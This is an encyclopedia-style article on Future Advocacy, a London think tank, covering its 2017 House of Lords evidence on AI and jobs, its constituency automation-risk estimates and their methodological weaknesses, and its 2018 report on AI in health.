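# Future Advocacy: Olly Buston's London think tank and its work on AI policy

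## Founding, first AI report and evidence to the House of Lords, 2015–2018

Future Advocacy is a small London organisation that pressed the British government in the second half of the 2010s to prepare for artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do tasks thought to need human intelligence. At the time, the term mostly meant machine learning for narrow tasks. The organisation published an early report on what governments should do about AI, estimated how many jobs automation threatened in different parts of the country, and worked on AI in medicine with Wellcome, the health research foundation. In 2019 it made deepfakes of Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn, using machine learning to alter videos so that each man seemed to say things he had not said.

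From the start, Future Advocacy worked both as a think tank that published research and proposals under its own name and as an advocacy consultancy that charged fees to clients who wanted to change government policy or business practice.

### Buston and the firm

Olly Buston, the founder and chief executive, campaigned against poverty before working on AI. According to his author profile in Board Agenda, he was a key architect of Make Poverty History, the 2005 British campaign on debt, aid and trade, and then spent seven years as Europe director of ONE, an anti-poverty campaign group. He had also run Walk Free, a movement against modern slavery. According to his profile on the website of the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, he also led Oxfam International's global education campaign from Washington and served as an executive director of the Labour Party.

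None of these jobs was technical. Buston brought from them a campaigner's habit of asking for something a minister could do. This habit shows in his evidence to Parliament, where nearly every answer ended with a task for government.

Future Advocacy began work in about 2015 and was incorporated on 1 December 2016, according to its entry in the official register, Companies House's *Company Overview for FUTURE ADVOCACY LTD (10507174)*. The directory entry *Future Advocacy AI Hubs* gives 2003 instead, which cannot be right because that is two years before Make Poverty History. Future Advocacy is a private limited company whose registered line of business is public relations and communications, and Companies House still listed it as active in 2024.

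Future Advocacy's client list suggests that most of its consultancy work was outside technology. An undated description on a recruitment site names the chef Jamie Oliver's company, the men's health charity Movember, the Elton John AIDS Foundation, WaterAid, the World Food Programme and Islamic Relief. Its research clients, listed separately, were closer to technology: the Open Data Institute, the World Wide Web Foundation, Wellcome, the NHS, and the Pathways for Prosperity Commission, which Melinda Gates co-chaired. According to a later National Farmers' Union biography, *Olly Buston, Chief Executive, Future Advocacy*, Buston himself led on policy and government relations for Oliver for seven years, with campaigns on food standards in trade deals and on junk food advertising to children.

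Neither client list shows who funded the firm's first AI report, which anyone judging research by a think tank that also sells advocacy would want to know. Future Advocacy calls itself "non-partisan" in a job advertisement, *Consultant*. That description is a little awkward given that its chief executive, Buston, had helped to run the Labour Party, but his evidence to the Lords supports it fairly well, because he complained that no party had thought hard enough about the harms of automation.

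### *An Intelligent Future?*

Buston's first AI report, *An Intelligent Future?*, was about how governments could "maximise the opportunities and minimise the risks" of AI, according to the ITU profile. A year later, he used almost the same words to introduce Future Advocacy to the House of Lords.

The report dates from autumn 2016, not 2017. The web address of the PDF contains a number that appears to be an upload time of 25 October 2016. Board Agenda also described the report as recently published in a note on Buston, whose article on the benefits and risks of AI appeared in the magazine on 13 December that year. The report seems to predate the company by about five weeks. The Commons Science and Technology Committee and the Obama White House also issued reports on AI that autumn.

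The House of Commons Library, which provides research to MPs, linked to the report repeatedly in a briefing on AI compiled after the November 2017 budget. The links appear near others to Accenture's forecast of AI-driven growth, press coverage of Bill Gates's proposal for a tax on robots, and a Royal Society survey of public attitudes. This is modest evidence of influence, since the briefing put a small firm's work in front of MPs and their staff alongside that of much larger bodies, but it does not show that anyone acted on the work.

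### The Lords inquiry

On 29 June 2017 the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, appointed a select committee to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. Select committees are groups of members who take written and oral evidence on a subject and publish recommendations. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (2017) asked for written evidence of no more than six pages by 6 September and heard witnesses through the autumn.

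Buston appeared at the eleventh session, on 14 November 2017, alongside Dame Henrietta Moore, director of the Institute for Global Prosperity at University College London, and Richard Susskind, who had written a doctorate on AI and law in the 1980s and advised the Lord Chief Justice on technology. UK Parliament's published transcript covers questions 95 to 104.

The chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, first asked how AI was changing work and what the next 10 to 15 years would bring. Buston said that repetitive tasks in predictable surroundings were the easiest to automate. The Industrial Revolution had automated physical tasks, he said, and an "intelligence revolution" was now automating intellectual ones. Much of the forecasting research built on a study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford. Later forecasters, including the OECD and the accountancy firm PwC, had refined it by looking at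 the separate tasks within a job. Buston also cited the consultancy McKinsey's finding that in 60 per cent of occupations, existing technology could automate more than 30 per cent of the tasks.

That last figure is easy to misread, because an employer whose software can do a third of a job may cut staff by a third, or may keep everyone and get more done. Buston told the committee that forecasters largely agreed that many jobs would go, but agreed much less on whether new jobs would outnumber them. He added that they expected the losses to fall unevenly, citing Future Advocacy's month-old estimates by constituency. He called the government's recent review of AI excellent on the opportunities, but said that ministers had done too little about the downsides.

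Both professors accepted the broad picture but placed the emphasis elsewhere. Moore thought the quality of work was a more pressing problem than the number of jobs, and said that at least 10 million people in Britain were already in very insecure work. Susskind thought most short-term claims about AI were exaggerated and most long-term ones understated.

### The argument with Viscount Ridley

The sharpest exchange was with Viscount (Matt) Ridley, a science writer and Conservative peer on the committee. He said people had issued bloodcurdling warnings about automation since the threshing machine. In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener had predicted that computers in factories would bring an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty", and in 1964 a commission had given President Johnson a similar warning. Ridley said employment had risen throughout, and asked why this time should be different.

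Susskind argued that the new machines would take on new jobs as well as existing ones. Earlier machines had taken over physical work and left people a range of mental work to move into, but nothing in his research suggested that people would keep an advantage in the new jobs over the very long run. He expected the 2020s to be a decade of redeployment, with a real shortage of work only in the 2030s or 2040s. Moore expected plenty of new jobs over the next 20 years and wanted to know what the country would do with the extra wealth.

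Buston argued that earlier upheavals had been worse than Ridley allowed, not that this time was different. He said that fascism, communism and the Second World War were arguably, to some extent, results of the inequalities the Industrial Revolution had created, and that societies had needed a long time to share the new wealth more fairly. Ridley interrupted to ask what had been fair about the 18th century. Buston replied that he was no historian of the period, suggested that industry had upset an equilibrium, even if an unfair one, and conceded, "That may be quite a weak answer." The chairman told them to continue the discussion offline.

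Buston's answer was weak as history. Fascism had many causes, and he gave the committee no evidence of how much the factory system contributed. But his answer contains a better argument, which doesn't depend on predicting what machines will be able to do. Ridley's evidence concerned total employment over many decades. Total employment can rise while people who lose their jobs never find comparable ones, or while whole towns lack work for a generation. Someone can accept everything Ridley said about the past and still want a government to plan for the transition.

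Buston said that many of the constituencies with the highest share of jobs at risk from automation were in the north and the Midlands, in places that earlier industrial decline had hit. He suggested that Donald Trump's election and the Brexit vote were partly reactions against automation, but gave no evidence for this. He thought a good future was possible in which machines worked more and people less, but that the path of least resistance led to more inequality, more unemployment and a loss of purpose.

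### Tax, basic income and regional plans

The Bishop of Oxford found this the most chilling evidence the inquiry had produced. He had spent most of his life in Yorkshire, among communities recovering from the loss of mines and steelworks, and he asked what the country should do now to prepare.

Buston answered that economists had long modelled an economy in which capital provides the infrastructure and labour does the work. If machines do the work, he argued, that model starts to break down, and so does a tax system that relies heavily on income tax, which also discourages employers from hiring. He did not want to tax robots individually. He thought Gates had probably floated the idea to start a conversation, and that it would be silly to count robots when most of them were software. He welcomed the trials of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, and saw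 potential in it. His reservation was that it would replace people's wages but not the sense of purpose they get from their jobs.

Susskind thought all of this was inadequate, because a basic income and "a little bit of tax on a robot" would not begin to address the concentration of data, software and hardware in very few hands. Moore approached the same problem through ownership, and wondered whether something like a sovereign wealth fund could pay a dividend to people who neither designed the machines nor profited from them directly. Buston had no comparable proposal on ownership.

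What he did have was a list of things to start on. When Lord Giddens, the sociologist, asked whether it was too early for government to act, Buston said it was "definitely not too early". He wanted:

- research into how unevenly the effects would fall, by region and by industry
- regional strategies covering investment, financial support and psychological support for people who lose their jobs
- pilots of ideas around basic income, and work on different tax models.

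He gave the example of call centres, which by his count employed about a million people, many of them in former industrial heartlands. Competition was fierce, so a large share of those jobs might go quite quickly once the software was good enough. The example supports his case better than the talk of fascism had, because it explains why losses could be sudden and concentrated in particular places. He admitted that people disagreed a great deal about when this would happen.

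Buston's requests were cautious. He asked the government to find out what might work before it needed the answer, but did not endorse a national basic income or name a tax he would introduce.

He also wanted the government to invest heavily in AI through its industrial strategy, and he expected large gains for health and education services. He warned that after Brexit the UK would still need to attract the best researchers from abroad. Asked what might slow the adoption of AI, he pointed to poor data and to low labour costs, which give companies less reason to automate.

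### Data and schools

Lord St John of Bletso asked whether companies should pay people for their data. Buston talked instead about consent, describing a "slightly farcical social dance" in which a customer ticks a box without reading the form, the company knows it, and the customer knows that the company knows. By default, he said, a company could keep a person's data for ever and take their friends' data too. He wanted people to give consent for a set period and a specific function, as part of a new deal on data between governments, businesses and citizens.

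He recognised that consent that expires has to be renewed, and that nobody wants to spend the day renewing it. He suggested that software "data assistants" might manage the permissions on a person's behalf, and agreed with the chairman that blockchain, a ledger shared across many computers, was another possible tool. When Lord St John pressed him on blockchain, he warned that his answer was "not a very good" one, and said only that the technology might be part of the solution. His remedy depended on products that hardly existed. Susskind doubted the whole idea of payment, because of the cost of tracing the value of each person's data.

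Asked whether the education system would prepare young people for a world of AI, Buston said no. He said that in the short term the country needed far more people with skills in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and that schools had to encourage girls into those subjects. In the long run, he thought, the jobs that humans kept longest would probably require creativity, empathy, dexterity and skill with other people. Since it is hard to teach a 44-year-old to be creative, he argued, this teaching had to start with small children. Susskind had said earlier in the session that machines were learning to detect and express emotion, so even work requiring empathy might not be safe from automation.

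At the end, each witness could make one recommendation. Susskind wanted a minister for AI in the Cabinet Office, and Moore wanted attention to how the country shared out the new wealth. Buston supported both and said that MPs had mentioned artificial intelligence just 19 times in the Commons the previous year. He recommended a White Paper (a government document that sets out plans for legislation or reform) on transforming education and training. It would cover science and technology in the short term, creativity and interpersonal skills, and ways of learning that make people more resilient.

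### What the committee took up

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* on 16 April 2018. In the report's summary, the committee's views on skills were close to Buston's. It called significant government investment in training imperative, expected retraining to become a lifelong necessity, and saw promise in the government's National Retraining Scheme. It also asked for more visas for people with valuable AI skills. It wanted schools to prepare all children for a world with AI and to teach the ethical design and use of technology, which was closer to what Moore had said than to anything in Buston's list.

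The committee shared his complaint about data but favoured different remedies. Its members agreed that the way organisations gather and use data had to change, and they supported data portability, which lets people move their data from one company to another, and data trusts, which manage access to data on agreed terms. The summary does not mention time-limited consent, the education White Paper, the basic income pilots, the new tax models or Susskind's proposed minister.

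The two also differed in tone. The members wrote that they had discussed a world without work and concluded that the real risks and opportunities of AI were "far more mundane", if still pressing. This conclusion went against Susskind's picture of the 2040s more than Buston's worries about call centres and the Midlands, which were themselves mundane. The report does have sections on inequality and on social and political cohesion, the two subjects Buston had pushed hardest.

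It is unclear how much of the overlap was due to him. He was one of three witnesses for ten of the inquiry's more than 220 questions, and many people in 2017 were asking for better training and more visas. The summary mostly leaves out the more distinctive parts of his evidence. The government's reply, *AI in the UK*, opened by welcoming the report and presented AI as key to the ambitions of its industrial strategy.

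### Autonomous weapons

Buston took no position before the committee that November on lethal autonomous weapons, and no member asked him about these weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. He came closest to the subject when he remarked in passing that militaries, like companies, were investing heavily in AI.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence discussed autonomous weapons in its chapter on mitigating the risks of AI. It set out the British government's definitions of automated and autonomous systems, and other countries' definitions of lethal autonomous weapons. The wording matters because states disagree on it, and a ban or limit covers only the weapons that fit its definition.

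## Estimates of jobs at risk from automation in each constituency, 2017–2020

A month before Buston appeared in front of the Lords, Future Advocacy published *The Impact of AI in UK Constituencies*. It estimated the share of jobs at high risk of automation by the early 2030s in nearly every constituency. National forecasts of this kind already existed, and Future Advocacy added the local breakdown. This was shrewd campaigning, because MPs who ignore a national average tend to look up the figure for their own constituency.

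In these estimates, a "high risk" job is one that a forecasting model rates as likely to be technically automatable by a given date. The rating does not cover whether an employer will automate the job or whether the person doing it will then be out of work.

### The calculation

Future Advocacy took its forecasts from PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017) instead of building its own model. In that paper, Richard Berriman, a machine learning specialist, and John Hawksworth, PwC's chief economist, estimated that up to 30 per cent of UK jobs could be at high risk of automation by the early 2030s. They started from an OECD survey of the tasks that workers do in more than 20 countries. Their algorithm related how automatable a job was to its tasks and to the worker's education and training. They counted a job as high risk if its estimated probability of automation was 70 per cent or more.

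Other forecasters had reached very different totals. Frey and Osborne's approach, which gives every job in an occupation the same probability, puts about 35 per cent of UK jobs at risk. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, using the OECD survey that PwC later used, estimated 10 per cent. Berriman and Hawksworth reran that analysis and concluded that its method had wrongly shifted risk estimates towards the moderate range. They may have been right, but a constituency map based on the 10 per cent estimate would have shown roughly a third as many jobs at risk.

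PwC also published a rate for each industry, and Future Advocacy needed only these. For each constituency, it multiplied the number of employees in an industry by PwC's national rate for that industry, added up the results, and divided by the total number of jobs:

R = (E₁r₁ + E₂r₂ + … + Eₙrₙ) ÷ (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ)

R is the share of the constituency's jobs at high risk, each E is the number of employees in one industry, and each r is PwC's rate for that industry.

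*Automation and Britain's New Political Landscape* (Pick, Chowdhury and Buston, 2020), Future Advocacy's later update, gives enough detail to do part of the calculation for Heywood and Middleton, a constituency in Greater Manchester.

| Industry | Jobs | PwC rate | Jobs at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 6,000 | 56.4% | 3,384 |
| Manufacturing | 5,000 | 46.4% | 2,320 |
| Retail | 3,500 | 44.0% | 1,540 |
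| These three together | 14,500 | 50.0% | 7,244 |

Half the jobs in these three industries are at high risk, compared with 39 per cent across the whole constituency. Another 4,500 people there work in business administration and support, where the rate is 37.4 per cent. Rates are much lower in construction (23.7 per cent), health and social work (17 per cent) and education (8.5 per cent), so jobs in those sectors lower a constituency's overall figure.

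### The 2017 results

The estimated share of jobs at risk ranged from 39.3 per cent in Hayes and Harlington, the west London seat of Labour's shadow chancellor John McDonnell, to 21.8 per cent in Edinburgh South. *These Are The Areas That Are Most At Risk From Job Automation* (McCall, 2017) listed the five seats with the highest shares and the five with the lowest. Crawley, North Warwickshire, Alyn and Deeside, and Brentford and Isleworth followed Hayes and Harlington at the top. The other four at the bottom were Glasgow North, Liverpool West Derby, Oxford East and Wirral West.

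The two lists fit poorly with Buston's warning to the Lords about the Midlands and the North. Three of the five highest seats are in the south-east of England, close to Heathrow or Gatwick airport, and four of the five lowest are in Scotland or the north-west. The warning may still hold for the hundreds of seats in between. But the formula gives high scores to seats with many transport, warehouse and factory jobs, wherever they are, so a seat near an airport can score as highly as a mill town.

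The map counts jobs by where people work, because its employment figures come from a survey of businesses. The Week's *Robots to replace one in five workers by 2030* gave the total for Hayes and Harlington as 92,150 workers, far more than the 50,000 or so jobs that Buston thought a constituency might have. Many people who work at Heathrow live outside the constituency, so McCall's claim that its residents would be the most affected doesn't follow from the data.

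The Week made two other mistakes. It warned that one in five workers risked losing their jobs, which confused jobs that could technically be automated with redundancies and used roughly the figure for the constituency with the lowest risk. It also said the study covered all 650 UK constituencies. Future Advocacy had no data for Northern Ireland's 18 seats, and Tech Monitor's *Will robots wipe out your town?* correctly said the study covered England, Scotland and Wales, which had 632 seats.

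Alongside the map, Future Advocacy released a poll of more than 2,000 people, which Left Foot Forward's *Here’s how automation will take up to 40 per cent of UK* attributed to YouGov. Only 2 per cent were very worried about losing their own job to automation, and 7 per cent were worried to some degree, while 28 per cent were worried about jobs in their local area. Future Advocacy presented the low numbers as a sign that the public had not noticed what was coming, but they could also mean that people expected their jobs to change rather than vanish, which is compatible with PwC's findings.

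Britons sound much gloomier now, though pollsters asked them a different question. In *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, 69 per cent of the public said they were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI, and 57 per cent thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it created. The two polls don't show how far worry about one's own job has grown, because people can fear for the economy and still feel safe at work, as the gap between 7 and 28 per cent suggested in 2017.

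Future Advocacy used the map to argue for the regional strategies and tax changes that Buston put to the Lords a month later. In April 2018 it also presented figures for every Welsh constituency at an event that PwC hosted with the CBI, Universities Wales and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, according to the commissioner's *The Impact of AI in Welsh Constituencies* (2018).

### Doubts in the Lords

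At the Lords session, Lord Levene asked all three witnesses how robust such predictions were. Their answers, at question 97 in the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, are the best contemporary criticism of the constituency estimates.

Susskind said there was "no evidence from the future" and called many of the predictions entirely unreliable. Forecasters took the work people do today, broke it into tasks, and asked which of them a machine could do. He thought this was fundamentally flawed, because technology often removes the need for a task without ever performing it. He had already given the example of surgery: in 50 years, he suggested, people may find it unbelievable that doctors used to cut bodies open. A study of which parts of an operation a robot could do would miss a treatment that made the operation unnecessary. He also complained of "quasi-science"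 from the big consulting firms. (He had himself just predicted a shortage of work in the 2030s and 2040s.)

Moore agreed that the predictions were "evidence light", but thought government had to take small steps with the evidence it had. She also thought industrial strategy would have to deal with specific places, so she considered Buston's work important.

Buston accepted most of this. He said the more interesting question might be how to build a different society, but a 55-year-old long-distance driver in Texas would still want to know what would happen to his job. He told the committee that working at constituency level added uncertainty because the samples were smaller. He also said it was "meaningless to stop" at the finding about Hayes and Harlington. He saw the figure as a reason to ask why it was so high and then to challenge the assumption behind it. He wanted to bring politicians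 and local employers together in each constituency, since employers would decide whether to hire people or deploy AI.

This was a better defence than his answer on the Industrial Revolution, since a rough number is enough if the map is meant to start a local conversation. But the main weakness was the reliance on national rates, not the small samples. Even with a perfect count of every job in Hayes, the estimate would have depended on rates that might not apply there.

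### Does the same rate apply everywhere?

Future Advocacy assumed that a retail job is as automatable in Kensington as in Grimsby. PwC's own results show that this kind of assumption can be badly wrong.

PwC compared the share of jobs at high risk of automation in the UK and other countries, separating the effect of a different mix of industries from the effect of the same industries being more or less automatable. Japan has more manufacturing than the UK, so its mix of industries alone would raise the share from the UK's 30 per cent to 34 per cent. But PwC's estimate for Japan was 21 per cent, because it found most industries there less automatable. In wholesale and retail, the Japanese rate was about 25 per cent, against 44 per cent in the UK, partly because Japanese sales staff spend more time planning and organising and less on manual tasks.

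If applied to Japan and the United States, Future Advocacy's formula would have put 34 per cent of jobs at risk from automation in Japan and 30 per cent in the US, whose mix of industries is close to Britain's. PwC's full model gave 21 per cent for Japan and 38 per cent for the US, so the formula would have ranked the two countries the wrong way round.

Places within Britain probably differ less from each other than Britain does from Japan. But PwC estimated that 32 per cent of British finance jobs were at high risk, compared with 61 per cent of American ones, and suggested that the City of London's highly educated professionals might explain the gap. A bank's back office in a northern town may be more like the American jobs, but Future Advocacy's formula gives it the same 32 per cent as an investment bank. If such offices do resemble the American jobs, the map understated the difference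 between London and the rest of the country. A larger difference would support Buston's argument about inequality, although he could not have shown it with his data.

Pick and colleagues described the Japanese example in their section on limitations and admitted that the mix of industries may not be the most important factor in some places. This is a rather damaging limitation, since the mix of industries is the only thing that varies between constituencies on their map.

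The estimates also have smaller gaps. The business survey excludes farms, the armed forces, and self-employed people who are not registered for VAT or payroll tax. The last exclusion probably leaves out some drivers and couriers, whose industry has one of the highest risk rates. Leaving out farms makes the estimates for rural seats slightly too high, because PwC's rate for agriculture is only 18.7 per cent.

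The estimates also leave out new jobs, which is a more serious limitation. PwC expected the wealth from automation to support new work, mostly in services, but would not say whether total employment would rise or fall. It had earlier estimated that 6 per cent of UK jobs in 2013, and about 10 per cent in London, were of kinds that did not exist in 1990. If new jobs keep appearing mostly in big cities, a map that shows only losses overstates the net loss of jobs nationally and understates the gap between regions.

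### The "red wall" update of 2020

At the December 2019 election the Conservatives won 24 seats with long Labour traditions, which the press called the "red wall". Boris Johnson had promised to "level up" the regions outside London and the South East. In February 2020 Future Advocacy repeated its calculation with 2018 employment figures and focused its new paper on these seats.

Pick and colleagues estimated that 8 million jobs in Great Britain, or 27 per cent, were at high risk of automation by the early 2030s. In the red wall seats the share was 32 per cent. Heywood and Middleton, which the Conservatives had won by 663 votes, now had the highest share in the country. PwC's rates had not changed since 2017, so the rankings changed because of the employment data, not new evidence about what machines could do.

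The paper's central finding, a gap of five percentage points, is less certain than it looks. Pick and colleagues also grouped constituencies by the size of their towns, and the averages ranged from 27.2 per cent in core cities to 29.7 per cent in medium-sized towns. All six averages are above the national figure of 27 per cent, so that figure cannot have been calculated in the same way. Probably one calculation weighted every job equally and the other weighted every constituency equally. If the red wall figure weights constituencies equally, the true gap is nearer three or four points. LabourList's *32% of jobs in ‘red wall’ seats at risk of automation* (2020) gave the national figure as 30 per cent, which is PwC's estimate for the whole UK and would reduce the gap to two points.

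The paper also contains several errors. It puts 66,000 of Britain's 3.9 million health jobs at risk, "or 17%", but 17 per cent of 3.9 million is about 660,000. The number of retail jobs at risk is 1.2 million on one page and 1.3 million on another (44 per cent of 2.8 million is 1.2 million). Germany's share is given as 38 per cent, which is PwC's figure for the US; its figure for Germany is 35 per cent. The introduction attributes the job counts to the Labour Force Survey, while the method section attributes them to the business survey. None of these errors changes the map, but the health figure makes the risk to that sector look about a tenth of its estimated size.

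The proposals were more specific than those Buston had taken to the Lords. Pick and colleagues wanted the government to:

- set up training centres for renewable energy work in the areas that automation would affect most
- move the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy from London to the North
- study local tax relief for companies that create jobs in those areas
- improve transport links and broadband there.

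The case for the training centres relied on an estimate of 1.33 million net new jobs if renewables supplied all of Britain's primary energy by 2030. That assumption is extremely demanding because it covers heating and transport as well as electricity. The paper also repeated the call for a tax system that would share the wealth from automation, again without naming a tax.

Pick and colleagues said it was too early to claim that digital technology had caused the shift in voting. The Institute for the Future of Work went further after the same election and argued that vulnerability to automation helped to explain the Conservative breakthrough. The five local authorities it found most vulnerable were Boston, Mansfield, Great Yarmouth, Harlow and South Holland, none of which corresponds to a seat on Future Advocacy's red wall list.

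### The ranking reverses

Five years later, the polling company Focaldata mapped exposure by constituency and found that the most exposed places were among the richest in the country. The top five seats in England and Wales in its paper *The "collar flip".... what if class politics shifted in the UK?* (2025) were Richmond Park, Hampstead and Highgate, the Cities of London and Westminster, Battersea, and Wimbledon. The least exposed areas included Great Grimsby and Stoke Central, which had both been on Future Advocacy's list of threatened red wall seats.

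The reversal is mainly due to a change in the technology. PwC considered robots and driverless vehicles as well as software, and its model gave high scores to jobs with a lot of manual and routine work. Focaldata used scores that compare human abilities with ten applications of AI, including reading comprehension, translation, language modelling and image recognition. Physical abilities score low on that scale, and management consultants score highest. More educated workers are now more exposed, whereas in PwC's estimates 46 per cent of workers with GCSEs or less were in high-risk jobs, compared with 12 per cent of graduates.

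The two maps also cover different people. Focaldata used census occupation data, which normally records people where they live, so a consultant who commutes from Richmond to an office in the City adds to Richmond's score. Future Advocacy would have counted that job in the City.

Exposure is a broader term than high risk. A job is exposed if AI could do some of its tasks or help a person do them. Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London gave MPs and their staff the example of a paralegal, whose work summarising cases is highly exposed but whose in-person interviews are hardly exposed at all. He too brought a constituency map. According to CPA UK's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), about 70 per cent of British roles have some exposure, but very little can be inferred from that figure about how many will disappear.

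The old and new maps agree mainly that clerical work is at risk. PwC put the automation risk in administrative and support services at 37.4 per cent, and the Greater London Authority's *London’s workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* found that more than 300,000 London workers, mostly in routine administrative roles, face the highest exposure and risk of automation. The Institute for the Future of Work estimates that around 600,000 Londoners have highly exposed jobs and little capacity to adapt, while just over half of London's jobs combine high exposure with a strong capacity to adapt. A measure that includes capacity to adapt is more useful to a minister deciding where to send help than a list with Richmond Park at the top.

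In 2017 Buston asked the government to research the regional effects itself. In October 2025 the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said his department had not recently assessed AI exposure by region, and pointed to a 2023 study by the Department for Education, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### What has happened to jobs

So far, British employment has not followed either map in any simple way. Serôdio's *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* used official survey data up to March 2026 and found that employment had grown by 5 to 10 per cent in the occupations most exposed to generative AI since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, and had fallen by 2 to 4 per cent in the least exposed. He did not attribute the growth to AI, because the exposed occupations had already been growing faster for years.

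Most of the decline was in building trades, machine operation, warehousing and delivery. Future Advocacy had worried about several of these jobs, but Serôdio blames planning restrictions, energy prices and other costs rather than automation. His evidence is strongest for construction, where output has fallen along with employment, because automation would have replaced workers without reducing output.

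Hiring gives more cause for concern. Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries, and King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that postings fell by an average of 6.1 per cent in occupations with many tasks that AI could automate. That figure is international and measures vacancies rather than employment. But the two findings can both be true. If an employer stops advertising for junior staff but keeps its existing workers, employment totals will barely change for some time, though people looking for a first job will notice before anyone else.

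## The 2018 report with Wellcome on AI in health

In April 2018, six months after its constituency map, Future Advocacy published *Ethical, Social, and Political Challenges of Artificial Intelligence in Health*. The report consisted largely of questions, and British regulators were still working on several of them in 2026.

The lead author, Matthew Fenech, had spent ten years as an NHS research doctor, specialising in diabetes and hormone disorders. In MDDUS's *Dr Robot will see you now* (2018), an interview for trainee doctors, he recalled once writing that robots would make better doctors than people, a view he no longer held. He said a machine might be better at making a diagnosis and prescribing a treatment, but he saw no evidence that one could come close to a compassionate person in the more nurturing parts of the job. He had left frontline care partly because he had so little time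 to talk to patients. In his diabetes clinic he would spend half of a ten-minute appointment reading blood sugar results, which he thought software could have done.

Accounts of Wellcome's part in the report differ. In *AI for physicians* (2019), an article for the Royal College of Physicians, Fenech called it a collaboration between the two organisations. His later biography, Life Science Integrates' *Matthew Fenech*, describes it as a Wellcome report, and the University of Edinburgh records a contribution to it as work for Wellcome. Future Advocacy published the report, but Wellcome probably paid for at least some of the work, since it gave the report a page in the funding section of its website and appears on Future Advocacy's list of research clients. The report's list of unanswered questions would also be useful to a research funder.

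### The poll

The team interviewed clinicians, technologists and ethicists, ran focus groups with patients, and commissioned a representative poll of UK adults. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* (Fenech and Buston, 2020) reports that 45 per cent of poll respondents agreed that AI should help diagnose disease. Only 17 per cent wanted it to take on other tasks that doctors and nurses perform, such as breaking bad news, and 63 per cent were against this.

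Fenech and Buston took the gap as a sign that the public understands the different tasks in healthcare better than people assume. They may be right, but the wording of the questions makes the answers hard to compare. AI "helps" with diagnosis in one question and "takes on" the work in the other. Someone who wants a human in charge of every task could say yes to the first and no to the second without considering diagnosis a special case.

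A later poll by the Royal College of Radiologists supports this reading. Only 22 per cent of the 1,021 adults favoured AI completely replacing specialist and cancer doctors in diagnosing and treating cancer, according to *Most Brits do not want AI to replace doctors, poll finds*, and 39 per cent preferred radiologists to use AI as a supplementary tool when reading scans. People seem to care at least as much about whether a doctor stays involved as about which task the software does.

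### Ten questions

Fenech, Strukelj and Buston described five uses of AI in health: running services more efficiently, early laboratory research, clinical care, tools for patients, and work on whole populations. One tool for patients was "Oli the elephant", a chatbot at Alder Hey Children's Hospital in Liverpool that answered children's questions about blood tests and operations. One difficulty was that a child might not know Oli was a machine.

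The authors then set out ten broad questions, which fall into five groups:

- Relationships and human decisions: what will AI do to relationships in health and care, and how does an algorithm's decision differ from a person's?
- Data and consent: how does AI change the use, storage and sharing of medical data, and should doctors always use new information just because software can produce it?
- Explainability: what follows for health if nobody can fully explain how an algorithm reached its answer?
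- Inequality: will these tools reduce health inequalities or make them worse?
- Regulation, trust and public-private deals: what do patients and the public want, how should governments regulate the tools, what makes an algorithm and its makers trustworthy, and what happens when public bodies and companies develop tools together?

Future Advocacy's *医療における人工知能に関する倫理、社会、政治的な課題* (2018), a Japanese translation of the report's summary, lists all 33 narrower questions that fall under these. The narrower questions are often better. One is whether a system that learns only from measurable information will miss what people can't measure. Another is whether doctors have a duty to use an algorithm that outperforms them, even if it is a "black box" and they can't follow how it works.

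### When the radiologist and the software disagree

The report called for more research on, among other topics, how to rank a human decision against a conflicting algorithmic one. Such a conflict would arise, for example, if a radiologist saw nothing on a chest scan but the software marked a possible tumour.

When the software and the radiologist disagree about a scan, following whichever has the better record will still often give the wrong answer. As an invented example, suppose the software reads 95 per cent of scans correctly, the radiologist reads 90 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 140 of every 1,000 scans, and the software will be right on 95 of those and the radiologist on 45. Always siding with the software is better than always siding with the radiologist, but it gives the wrong answer in about a third of the disputed cases. To do better,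 the radiologist needs some way of telling which disputed scans the software has misread.

An explanation from the software could help with that. Fenech and Buston pointed out that medicine has always relied on one black box, the human brain, and that doctors readily invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. The difference is that a patient or colleague can question a doctor.

Fenech and Buston distinguished between explaining fully how a model works and explaining only the parts that matter to the person asking. In the chest scan case, the radiologist needs to know which patch of the image set off the alert, and the patient needs to know why someone is proposing a biopsy, but neither needs a description of the whole network. So they preferred explanations fitted to the user and the risk, with more depth for riskier uses and more vulnerable patients, over a rule that every algorithm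 must be fully explainable. The one requirement they wanted strictly enforced was that developers and health services make it absolutely clear to patients when an algorithm is supporting or making a decision.

This position is sensible, but an explanation can satisfy a listener without accurately describing how the software got its answer, the same complaint Fenech and Buston had made about doctors. Regulators therefore still need evidence from trials and hospital use that the tool works.

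### Who is liable for a missed tumour?

The 2018 report left open who should be held responsible for an algorithm's error, for example when the software misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees with it. Two years later, Fenech and Buston described an approach from the Canadian Association of Radiologists in which liability depends on how much the software does by itself.

Most medical AI at the time only assisted clinicians, and the manufacturers' formal statements of intended use limited it to that role. A radiologist using such a tool would be liable for errors. As software acts more independently, liability shifts towards the manufacturer, if the radiologist can prove they used the tool exactly as intended. The hospital could also be liable if it deployed the tool badly.

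A patient who sued the manufacturer might still struggle to prove that the algorithm caused the harm, since nobody may be able to explain its output. Fenech and Buston thought the law might come to favour *res ipsa loquitur* ("the facts speak for themselves"), an approach that would require the manufacturer to rebut the case against it. Claimants have already used this approach successfully over injuries from machinery.

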